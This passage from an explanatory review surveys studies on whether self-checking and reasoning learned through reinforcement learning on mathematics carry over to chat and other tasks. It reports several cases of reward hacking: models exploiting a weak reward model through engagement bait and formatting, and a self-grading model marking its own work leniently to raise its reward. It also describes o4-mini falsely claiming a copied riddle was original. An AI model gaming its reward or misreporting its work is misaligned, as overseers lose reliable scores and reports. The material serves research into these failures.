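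The judge-first model also used fewer words such as "but" that often signal backtracking, so counting those words would not have revealed its progress. Such counts can also overstate checking. Li and colleagues found more self-checking words across subjects after training models on single problems, like the one about the polygon, than after training on a large set. Some responses used programs to validate results in physics and chemistry. In mathematics, responses included error messages such as "Timed out", as if a program had actually run.

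Training a model to judge can also help when the training contains no mathematics. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of possible next actions in a simulated household, one from an expert and one from the model itself, and rewarded it only for picking the expert's. The model then completed 62% of the household tasks, up from 50%, although it had practised only choosing actions, not producing them. It also scored higher than the original model on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Here too the researchers scored only the answers, so the model may have become better at reasoning in general without becoming better at finding errors in its own work.

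## Training experiments across domains: from checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Outside mathematics, Duo and colleagues used tests whose answers could be marked right or wrong. Open-ended requests have no such answers, so researchers usually ask another language model to choose between responses from differently trained models.

### One recipe, different prompts and rewards

A model trained by RLVR on mathematics usually differs from one trained with a reward model on conversations in both its training prompts and the way its answers are rewarded. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm and number of passes through the data.

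The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or a reward model.

In the table, HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the AIME score is an average over three years. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compared each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, so the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won.

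| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
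| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RLVR on mathematics more than doubled the Arena-Hard score and raised AlpacaEval from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on chat prompts with a reward model produced much higher scores on both. It also nearly matched RLVR on mathematics and code, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics and the reward model had no reference answers.

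The prompts and the reward both affected conversational performance. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, perhaps because there is little basis for preferring one correct solution to a competition problem over another. On web questions, the same change added 7.8 points. Training on a larger number of verifiable questions didn't make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 65.0%.

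The chat-trained model also wrote longer responses, which judges often favour. But when Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained model by 77.0% to 62.8%. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the two models in the same order but gave them much lower scores, 40.5% and 32.8%. It didn't score the untrained model, so the size of the gain from mathematics training under that judge is unknown.

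### Learning to answer at all

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it may fail to answer a request or to stop after answering. On Arena-Hard, the share of responses that hit the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after RLVR on mathematics. If every response that no longer hit the limit had turned from a loss into a win, a simple win rate would have risen by about 22 points, more than half of the actual gain of nearly 38. This is only a rough guide, because Arena-Hard gives decisive wins and losses triple weight. Some of those responses surely still lost, but the model may also have had other problems of form before RLVR.

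The timing also suggests that the model was learning to answer. After one pass through the mathematics problems, it scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval and 7.3% on HumanEval, far below where it had started. After five passes, it scored 27.2% and 81.1%, and ten more passes added less than three points to either score. Yin and colleagues think the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each model learned the response format.

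Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a cleaner test because it could already follow instructions. The same mathematics training raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0% to 27.2%, and its AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to 23.3%. Chat training with the reward model raised them to 45.9% and 35.1%. Llama also improved less in mathematics than the Qwen model, with MATH500 rising from 43.6% to 46.8%, so it had less improvement to carry over to chat. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the Qwen model's chat gain came from learning to give complete answers.

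Yin and colleagues ran all their models with thinking mode off, so the models wrote step-by-step solutions without first producing a long reasoning trace. The median response on MATH500 was 466 tokens before training and between 433 and 557 tokens afterward, which leaves little room for extra checking. The study therefore shows that answer quality can carry over from mathematics to conversation, but it does not show that checking does.

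### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly released models on twelve benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, four covered other reasoning such as science, code and planning, and four covered what they call non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. They measured transfer by comparing relative gains:

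relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics

An index of 50 means the other tasks improved half as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative index means they got worse. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine models listed as trained by imitating written solutions. It was positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −6.8.

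These models differed in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions with reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model, using only those that had right answers. Another was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. The table gives their average scores in percent.

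| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage than imitation, but the evidence that it improved performance on non-reasoning tasks is weaker. Its index of 29.3 on those tasks comes mostly from CoQA, a set of questions about text passages. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, and without it the index would be below 5. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose by less than one point.

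CoQA scores also seem to depend heavily on the form of the answer. Qwen's own finished 14B model scored 44.1% with thinking turned off and 2.6% with it turned on. On IFEval, turning thinking on lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 42.9%. So some of the loss from imitation may come from the way these tests handle long traces. But long traces can't explain all of it, because a third copy, which imitated solutions written without thinking, scored 41.4% on IFEval. That is slightly below the 42.3% of the copy that imitated reasoning traces.

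In one example, the task was to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The model trained by reinforcement learning did both. The imitation-trained model wrote "Let me check the example again", went over the instructions for more than 3,000 repetitive tokens, and still had not written the email when the printed response broke off. It had picked up the wording of a check from mathematics without the ability to settle the question it was checking. This is a single case, but it shows that more checking language outside mathematics can accompany a worse answer.

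In the version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Huan and colleagues change their explanation and conclude that transfer depends on whether training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it produced itself. On-policy training helps transfer with both reinforcement learning and supervised learning. A developer who trains a small model on a larger model's reasoning traces therefore has less reason to expect the benefits to carry over, even if those traces include careful checks of the mathematics.

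### Models that could already answer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 openly released models with the models they were trained from, using 16 question sets in mathematics, code and knowledge-based fields such as law, medicine and finance. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points in the fields a model had trained on and lowered it by an average of 3.19 points in other fields. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge questions.

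Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside their training fields, twelve of the 18 models got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. The model that gained the most was a pretrained coding model given reinforcement learning on code. Its score on PubMedQA, a test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, rose from 7.6% to 63.2%. The first score is much lower than guessing would achieve, so the model must have been failing to give usable answers before the training, as Yin and colleagues' untrained model often did. A smaller model from the same family fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on legal questions.

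For a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote reasoning traces. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based reasoning, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere. Most of that loss came from one test of financial questions, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. Scores on the other four knowledge tests changed by less than three points in either direction, and most coding scores rose. Mathematics training therefore had little effect on this model's answers to knowledge questions, except on the financial test.

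More training didn't help outside mathematics. In a run that Hu and colleagues tested every 100 steps, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points over 1,200 steps, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

Repeating the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised average accuracy outside mathematics by 1.41 points, but some individual scores changed much more. The score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model much medicine, so the MedQA gain probably came from learning to work through a question before answering, or to give answers in a form that the marking program could read.

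All three studies found that mathematics training tends to help with code. Their results differ on tasks less like mathematics, and much of that difference comes from the starting models. Both Yin and colleagues and Huan and colleagues saw their clearest gains in pretrained models, which had a lot to learn about answering questions. Hu and colleagues mostly studied models that could already answer questions, and their results look more like the small gains Yin and colleagues saw with Llama.

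How much a model can write while reasoning during training may also matter. The mathematics-trained model in Yin and colleagues' study scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both before and after training. Huan and colleagues' model improved from 42.6% to 57.7%. It could write up to 16,000 tokens during training, but it was also more than three times as large and trained on more problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

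The studies also measured different things. Hu and colleagues used only questions with fixed answers, and nearly all the questions Huan and colleagues used were of this kind. A model can get better at planning a meal without getting better at recalling medical facts, so their results don't show what happens on open-ended requests.

### Better than an untrained model, worse than a chat model

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested models on open-ended requests and concluded that reasoning learned through RLVR does not carry over well to such requests. They compared four openly released models trained on mathematics with their own models trained on chat. On WildBench, which scores responses to real users' requests from −100 to 100, the mathematics-trained models scored between −29.8 and 15.8, while the chat-trained models scored between 31.0 and 50.4.

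This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, but the two studies used different comparisons. By Huan and colleagues' classification, three of the four mathematics-trained models were trained by imitation, so their weak results are little evidence about reinforcement learning. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained by reinforcement learning from a pretrained model that Bhaskar and colleagues also tested. That pretrained model scored −65.8 on WildBench and 4.5% on AlpacaEval, while the mathematics-trained version scored 4.9 and 35.4%. Mathematics training was again associated with a large improvement over the pretrained model, but still left the model clearly behind those trained on chat.

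The comparison with a chat-trained model is usually more useful to a developer, since nobody would release a purely pretrained model as an assistant. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, at least as high as with either kind of training alone. These results give no reason to rely on transfer when a developer can train on the open-ended task directly.

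### Rewarding responses that follow a reasoning trace

If the habits learned in mathematics don't carry over far enough, developers can train a model directly to think about open-ended requests. Bhaskar and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Flash write simulated reasoning traces and responses for about 6,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on them. They then applied reinforcement learning on 7,500 requests from real users. The model wrote a trace and a response, and a reward model scored the response. They also tried applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models without the fine-tuning.

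Each of these models had a partner trained in the same way but without the traces. This is a much better test of thinking than a comparison between unrelated models. In all six comparisons, the thinking model scored higher on an average of three chat benchmarks, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. The largest gain came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 44.0 with thinking and 35.8 without. Human judges also preferred a thinking model's responses to its partner's.

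Thinking helped less with facts recalled from memory. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the thinking model did worse in four of the six comparisons. This fits the earlier argument that rechecking seldom helps when the model doesn't know the answer. A response to an open-ended request has more that rechecking can fix, such as a missing section or an overlooked instruction.

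Bhaskar and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the model's reasoning traces on the 1,024 WildBench requests before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model tended to plan section by section, in order. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. When asked for a series of tweets, for example, the trained model checked its plan against a checklist and noted what to change before writing.

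This looks like self-checking, and some of it involves a real test, since a model can compare a plan with its instructions. But the fine-tuning examples had already taught the model to use checklists. The experiment also compares using a whole trace with using none, so the gain could come from planning and drafting as easily as from checking.

The benefit also depends on the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training of one Llama model with two other reward models. The thinking model averaged 39.0 on chat with the stronger one and 14.8 with the weaker one. Thinking also lowered the creative writing score under the weaker reward model, from 71.2 to 63.3. Non-thinking models exploited the reward through surface features such as bullet lists, while thinking models used subtler tricks such as engagement bait. A model that reasons longer about its response may also get better at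 working out what the reward model scores highly.

### Turning a request into a checklist

Another approach tries to give an open-ended request some of the structure of a verifiable task. In *Soft-RLVR*, the method behind *Soft-SVeRL* from the company Cohere, a language model turns each request into a list of yes-or-no questions about its requirements. A second model, the verifier, decides which requirements the response meets. For example, a user might ask for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and a set phrase at the end. A response that leaves out the authors but meets the other four requirements earns a reward of 0.8.

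Cohere trained its small Command R7B model in this way on about 56,000 prompts and then tested it on IFEval, whose requirements a program can check. Training with checklists written and marked by language models raised the score from 73.9% to 85.0% with the larger of two outside verifiers. Training with exact, rule-based checks raised it to 88.9%, so the checklists achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

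The starting model had already received extra training on mathematics and code. When Cohere used it as the verifier without further training for that job, instruction following hardly improved. In this case, training on verifiable tasks did not produce a judge good enough to train a model on a different task. This doesn't rule out transfer from larger models trained by RLVR, because this model is small and its extra training on mathematics and code was supervised.

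Writing the checklist was a separate difficulty. Cohere compared checklists from different sources at an earlier point in training, using the same verifier. The score was 75.1% with checklists by the starting model, 82.4% with checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. A verifier can't reward a requirement that isn't on the list. In the example of the friend's expenses, a judge can check whether the advice considers the manager's approval only if someone thought to include it. The IFEval results don't show how well a model would write such a list, because IFEval tests requirements that a program can check.

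### When the model marks its own checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* removes the outside verifier and has the model grade its own responses. The model can then increase its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of what it writes. In the simplest version, the model became too lenient in grading itself, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

The detection rate d and false-alarm rate f from the earlier formula show why this is tempting. Suppose a response meets a share s of its requirements. The judge approves a requirement that was met with probability 1 − f and one that wasn't with probability 1 − d, so the average reward is:

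reward = s·(1 − f) + (1 − s)·(1 − d)

With s = 0.8, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the reward is 0.76. If the model learned to meet every requirement and kept judging the same way, the reward would rise to 0.9. If it left its responses as they were and approved everything, the reward would reach its maximum of 1, but the detection rate would fall to zero and the model's judgments would be useless as a check.

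Cohere limited the problem by training the verifier on examples with known labels and on selected responses from the model's recent training. It also took several votes on each requirement and penalised overly generous marking. The best run reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points. The main runs with outside verifiers lasted 500 steps, so their larger gains aren't directly comparable. All the stabilised runs needed labelled examples, so the self-judging model still relied on an external standard.

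Labels like these are easy to get for a requirement such as a closing phrase, but much harder for ethical advice. A model that grades its own ethical advice could become more lenient in the same way, and there would be no benchmark like IFEval to reveal it.

### The same score from different causes

Most of these experiments report how good the final responses were. Suppose a model gets 60% of some questions right, and after mathematics training it gets 68.5%. Its first answers may simply have improved. Or its first answers may be no better than before, but it has learned a check that flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and gets half of the flagged questions right on the second attempt. By the formula for the value of a check:

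0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.085

A model can reach the same score by learning to spot its mistakes or by only improving its first answers, but the difference matters to users. A model that can spot its mistakes could warn users about an answer it cannot fix, while one that only gives better first answers may be no better than before at detecting the mistakes that remain. On open-ended requests, a model can also win more comparisons because its style suits the judge.

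To separate these causes, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without the check. They can record its answer before and after the check, cut the check out of the trace, or give one model another model's reasoning. For an open-ended request, they can plant a flaw in a draft, such as a forgotten instruction, and see whether the model finds it more often than it objects to a sound draft. Hu and colleagues labeled verification steps in reasoning traces, but they used traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare how reasoning differs between subjects. Their labels don't show whether training on mathematics changed how any model checked its work.

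## What the reasoning text shows about checks

A reasoning trace often contains several answers to the same problem. The model works out an answer, writes "wait, let me verify", and then gives an answer again, sometimes a different one. Researchers can compare these answers to see what each check changed.

### Answers before and after a check

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared successive answers from eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then marked every line in the traces that gave an answer to the problem. People reviewed 426 of these candidate answers and agreed with 94% of them. The paper treated the text between consecutive candidate answers as a check.

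A check is confirmatory if it leaves the answer the same, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Over 90% of the checks were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. In the remaining checks, the model replaced one wrong answer with another or abandoned a right one. The models produced 17% to 48% of their tokens after the first answer, but these tokens raised their average accuracy by only about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

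These figures make checking look less useful than it is. A check can only correct a wrong answer, and most first answers were right. A model that states the same right answer seven times also adds six confirmatory checks to the count. The share of wrong first answers that ended up right is more informative. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 81.2% of the time and its final answer 84.7%, a gain of 3.5 points, or 19% of its wrong first answers. For the other seven models, the share is between 7% and 17%. These shares are net of the right answers that a model abandoned, so the models corrected at least this many wrong ones.

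The averages also don't show the large differences between easy and hard problems. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results, with the hardest competition problems first and the easiest set last.

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | Answers per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.3 |
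| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 5.8 |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 |

Checking repaired almost none of the wrong answers on the 2024 AIME, but it seems to have repaired two-thirds of those on MATH500. Some of the difference may be measurement error, since the language model misread about 6% of the candidate answers and the gain on MATH500 was only 5.2 points. But the pattern fits the formula for the value of a check. If a problem is well within a model's ability, a wrong first answer is probably a slip, and a second attempt will usually succeed. If the problem is too hard, the model won't find the right answer even when it correctly doubts its first one.

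Six of the eight models gave more answers per trace on MATH500 than on either AIME set. Magistral-Small, for example, gave 9.3 on MATH500 and about 4 on the AIME problems. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is poorly matched to difficulty, because the models check most where they make the fewest mistakes. However, models write much more before their first answer on hard problems, and this method doesn't count checks made before that answer.

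Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even fewer cases where checking fixed a failed answer. They examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ (a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen) wrote after answering mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five failed answers, all of which had been wrong only in their formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong.

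Comparing first and final answers also helps show how much of a training gain comes from better first answers and how much from better checking. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later checks by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore hardly improved these models' ability to correct a wrong first answer.

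Imitating good examples had much the same effect. Kang and colleagues cut existing reasoning traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two small models on equal amounts of text from each version. Models trained on the six-answer traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the one-answer traces, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. They also varied the share of training traces in which a check corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. Even when every trace contained a successful correction, the models got no better at correcting themselves. After a wrong answer, the Llama model got the next one right 5% to 6% of the time regardless of the share, and the Qwen model did so about 4% of the time.

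### Checks within the working

A model can also check an intermediate step before it has an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in mathematics traces from four reasoning models. Often about a third of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of these comments rechecked an earlier result, while others changed the approach to the problem. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result.

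To find out whether the rechecks mattered, Long and colleagues blocked them. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, their program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Blocking every recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 points in the three models they tested. When they blocked only those that resembled past rechecks in which the model had rarely found an error, average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, and the traces were 8% to 9% shorter. Many of the rechecks were therefore unnecessary, but a few were useful.

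The share of useful rechecks also depends on which problems they come from. Long and colleagues built their collection of past rechecks from older competition problems, and the model had found or corrected an error in about 30% of those rechecks, at least twice the share in their first analysis.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, report more favourable results for these early checks. They used language models to divide 1,260 traces into steps and label how each step related to earlier ones. On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly contradicted one of its earlier steps, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Of the replacements, 20% led to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps.

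These figures cover only the checks in which the model objected to something, so they leave out any mistakes it checked and approved. The 64% suggests a high rate of false alarms, since most of the steps the models overruled were judged correct. But the language model that judged the steps may have missed some errors.

Newer models may check more effectively than those in most of these studies. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2 monitored its own work more in correct traces than in incorrect ones, while the older DeepSeek-R1 did not. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) similarly reports that recent open models working on hard mathematics used a larger share of their tokens for planning and verification in correct responses, and a larger share for exploration in incorrect ones. This doesn't prove that verification made the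 responses correct, because a model that has found nothing promising has little to verify.

### What a confirmatory check is worth

A check that leaves a model's answer unchanged could still be useful, because it might justify more confidence in that answer. Similarly, an accountant has better reason to trust a total after adding up the column twice and getting the same result.

How much more depends on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. If an answer is right with probability p before the check, then the probability that it is right after passing is:

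p·(1 − f) / (p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·(1 − d))

If 70% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.7) and its check flags 80% of wrong answers (d = 0.8) and 10% of right ones (f = 0.1), an answer that passes the check has a 0.91 probability of being right. If the check flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, that probability stays at 0.7, however careful the check sounds. A check that flags 10% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones raises it only to 0.72. The low repair rates in mathematics might come from checks this weak, although a model can also have a justified doubt and fail to resolve it.

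A second check helps only if it could catch something the first one missed. In the example with d = 0.8, passing a second, independent check would raise the probability from 0.91 to 0.98, while repeating the first check in the same way would leave it at 0.91.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a check repeats a mistake. The problem asks how many ways three different mathematics books and five different English books can be arranged on a shelf if the books on each subject must stay together. Either subject can come first, so there are 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440 ways, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. At one point, the model returns to an approach in which the block of mathematics books can start in any of six positions. It calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct".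 It multiplied correctly, but it should not have counted all six positions, because most of them would split up the English books.

Liu and colleagues also had models continue several times from the same point, and often a model started such a check in some continuations and moved on in others. They then stopped five models from writing "wait" wherever the word had a low probability. Responses became 8% to 19% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy.

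Checks that appear to use different methods may not be independent, so their agreement can look like stronger confirmation than it is. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes 697 traces in which models gave wrong answers to counting tasks. In 57 of them, the model named an answer before counting anything, and every later check agreed with that answer, even when the model claimed to have used another method. The text of a trace can't show whether a model had settled on its answer before it wrote the check. Finding out would require measuring the model's internal activations.

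Some confirmations do indicate, though only roughly, whether a step is correct. Lee and colleagues compared remarks such as "looks good" and "I am not sure" with the quality of the steps they referred to. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that a model approved were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was uncertain about and 45.6% of those it rejected or doubted.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on debate questions, such as whether to ban flag burning. Models tended to approve of arguments that people had rated as strong and to express doubt about weaker ones. This is evidence that a model's remarks about its own work can reflect its quality even when there is no correct answer. It doesn't show that the ability came from training on mathematics, or that the remarks improved the final response. A model may also have learned which arguments people like without being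 able to judge whether they are sound.

### Looking for the cause of an error

Chen and colleagues distinguish looking for an error from working out its cause. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 found that its triangle had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just one part of the triangle. It then traced the error to coordinates it had taken from the diagram's drawing code, which used a different scale, and started again. Such diagnoses were rare. Usually the model only looked back over its work, and when it started again, it often did so without identifying what had gone wrong.

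Models' failure to repair wrong answers seems to be partly a matter of habit, because they could often do better when prompted. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had given a wrong answer and failed to repair it. They cut off each reasoning trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for causes, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases. But the experiment included only cases that started with a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

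Chen and colleagues also read traces in which DeepSeek-R1 answered everyday commonsense questions. The model got nearly all of them right, so the researchers couldn't compare correct traces with incorrect ones. It used many stock phrases of self-monitoring but made little attempt to diagnose anything. Checking phrases were therefore common outside mathematics too, even on questions where the model had little to correct.

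### Retrying a writing task

Corrective checks are harder to count on open-ended requests, where an answer seldom changes from plainly wrong to plainly right. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, dealt with this by choosing a writing task with strict rules. They asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

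Each new question had to be clear, have an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, involve only simple mathematics, and not copy an existing question from the test. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. People who graded a sample agreed only moderately with these verdicts. Each model that wrote questions completed eight sessions of four questions. Of the 256 questions in total, only 59 (23%) passed.

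The researchers then told the model which questions it had failed, and had it explain the failures and write advice for its next attempt. It retried the failed questions in four ways, using its explanation, a list of keywords, step-by-step instructions or no advice. The pass rate rose to an average of 44% across the four.

Of the 567 retries that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first attempt. Four retries for each of the 197 failed questions should make about 788 retries, so about 61% of all retries repeated the original kind of failure and 28% succeeded. Some repetition was expected because a few kinds of failure were very common. If the kind of failure in each failed retry had been drawn at random from the observed mix, 75% would have matched the first attempt. Counting questions instead of retries gives a similar result, with the same kind of failure repeated for 97 of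 the 120 questions in that count (81%).

Because the researchers told the models which questions had failed, the study doesn't show how well models notice their own mistakes. It measured only r in the formula, the chance that a second attempt succeeds, which was about 0.28. Most of the gain seems to have come from having another try. Retries with keywords or instructions did no better than retries without advice. Retries with an explanation did slightly better, with 128 failures compared with 143 without advice.

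In one reasoning trace, OpenAI's o4-mini stated the right rule and then broke it. The model wrote that it must not copy from the test. It then proposed a riddle about lily pads spreading exponentially over a lake, wrote that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test, and submitted it. The riddle is one of the test's classic questions. When the model tried again, it gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the original questions when asked, so o4-mini could have actually checked by writing out that list and comparing the riddle with it.

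Five of the eight models were reasoning models, and they did no better than the other three. Weatherhead and colleagues report that the pass rate rose by 0.036 for reasoning models (40 sessions) and 0.111 for the others (24 sessions). However, these figures conflict with the paper's per-model results, in which both groups improved by about 0.216 on average. Only the 0.216 figure fits the overall rise from 23% to 44%. The study therefore shows no advantage for reasoning models, but it gives no good evidence that they were worse at using a second attempt. With just eight sessions per model, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

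The task also seems to have been harder when the models had more freedom. Their pass rate rose from 29% to 60% in the half of the sessions where they looked for existing trick questions from outside the test, but only from 17% to 28% in the half where they had to invent questions from scratch. Both versions still had rules that a grader could apply, such as the ban on copying.

### One model's thinking, another model's answer

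Another way to study a reasoning trace is to give it to a different model. In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) had one model write the thinking for a question. A second model then received the question with this thinking already in place and wrote the final answer. The trace must contain something useful if thinking from a stronger model leads to better answers. If the answers depend more on which model writes them, the skill lies mainly in writing the final answer.

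Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3 model, and the table shows results for the smallest and largest. MATH is the percentage of 200 difficult mathematics problems answered correctly, and AlpacaEval is again the percentage of comparisons won.

| Thinking from | Answer from | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0 | 61.2 |
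| 8B | 8B | 83.5 | 67.7 |

In mathematics, scores depended almost entirely on which model did the thinking. Given the larger model's thinking, the small model scored almost as well as the larger one, and having the larger model write the answer made no real difference. On AlpacaEval, the larger model's thinking raised the small model's score by 10.6 points, but having the larger model write the answer raised it by 15.2.

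So thinking helped on general questions, although it mattered less than in mathematics. The paper's title goes further than this result, and the comparison varies the size of the model rather than whether it received RLVR. To test the title directly, researchers could collect thinking from one model before and after RLVR on mathematics, then have a fixed model use each version's thinking to answer general questions.

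Li and colleagues also measured how strongly a reasoning trace determines the final answer. They had a model write eight traces for each question and then eight answers from each trace. On MATH, answers from the same trace were nearly always all correct or all wrong, with only 4.7% in the minority on average. This makes sense if the trace usually contains the solution and the model only has to report it.

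For general questions, the experiment used ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists in many fields, and a reward model scored the answers. Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight answers from each reasoning trace. The average score typically varied about 0.65 times as much between traces as individual scores varied within a trace, so the score depended more on how the model wrote the answer than on which trace it followed. The thinking still had some effect, because chance alone would have produced a ratio of only about 1/√8, or 0.35.

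### Where the reward goes

If the score depends mostly on the final answer, a model can earn more reward by writing better answers without improving its thinking. Li and colleagues tested this by training models on ExpertQA with the reward model and then combining thinking and answers from before and after training.

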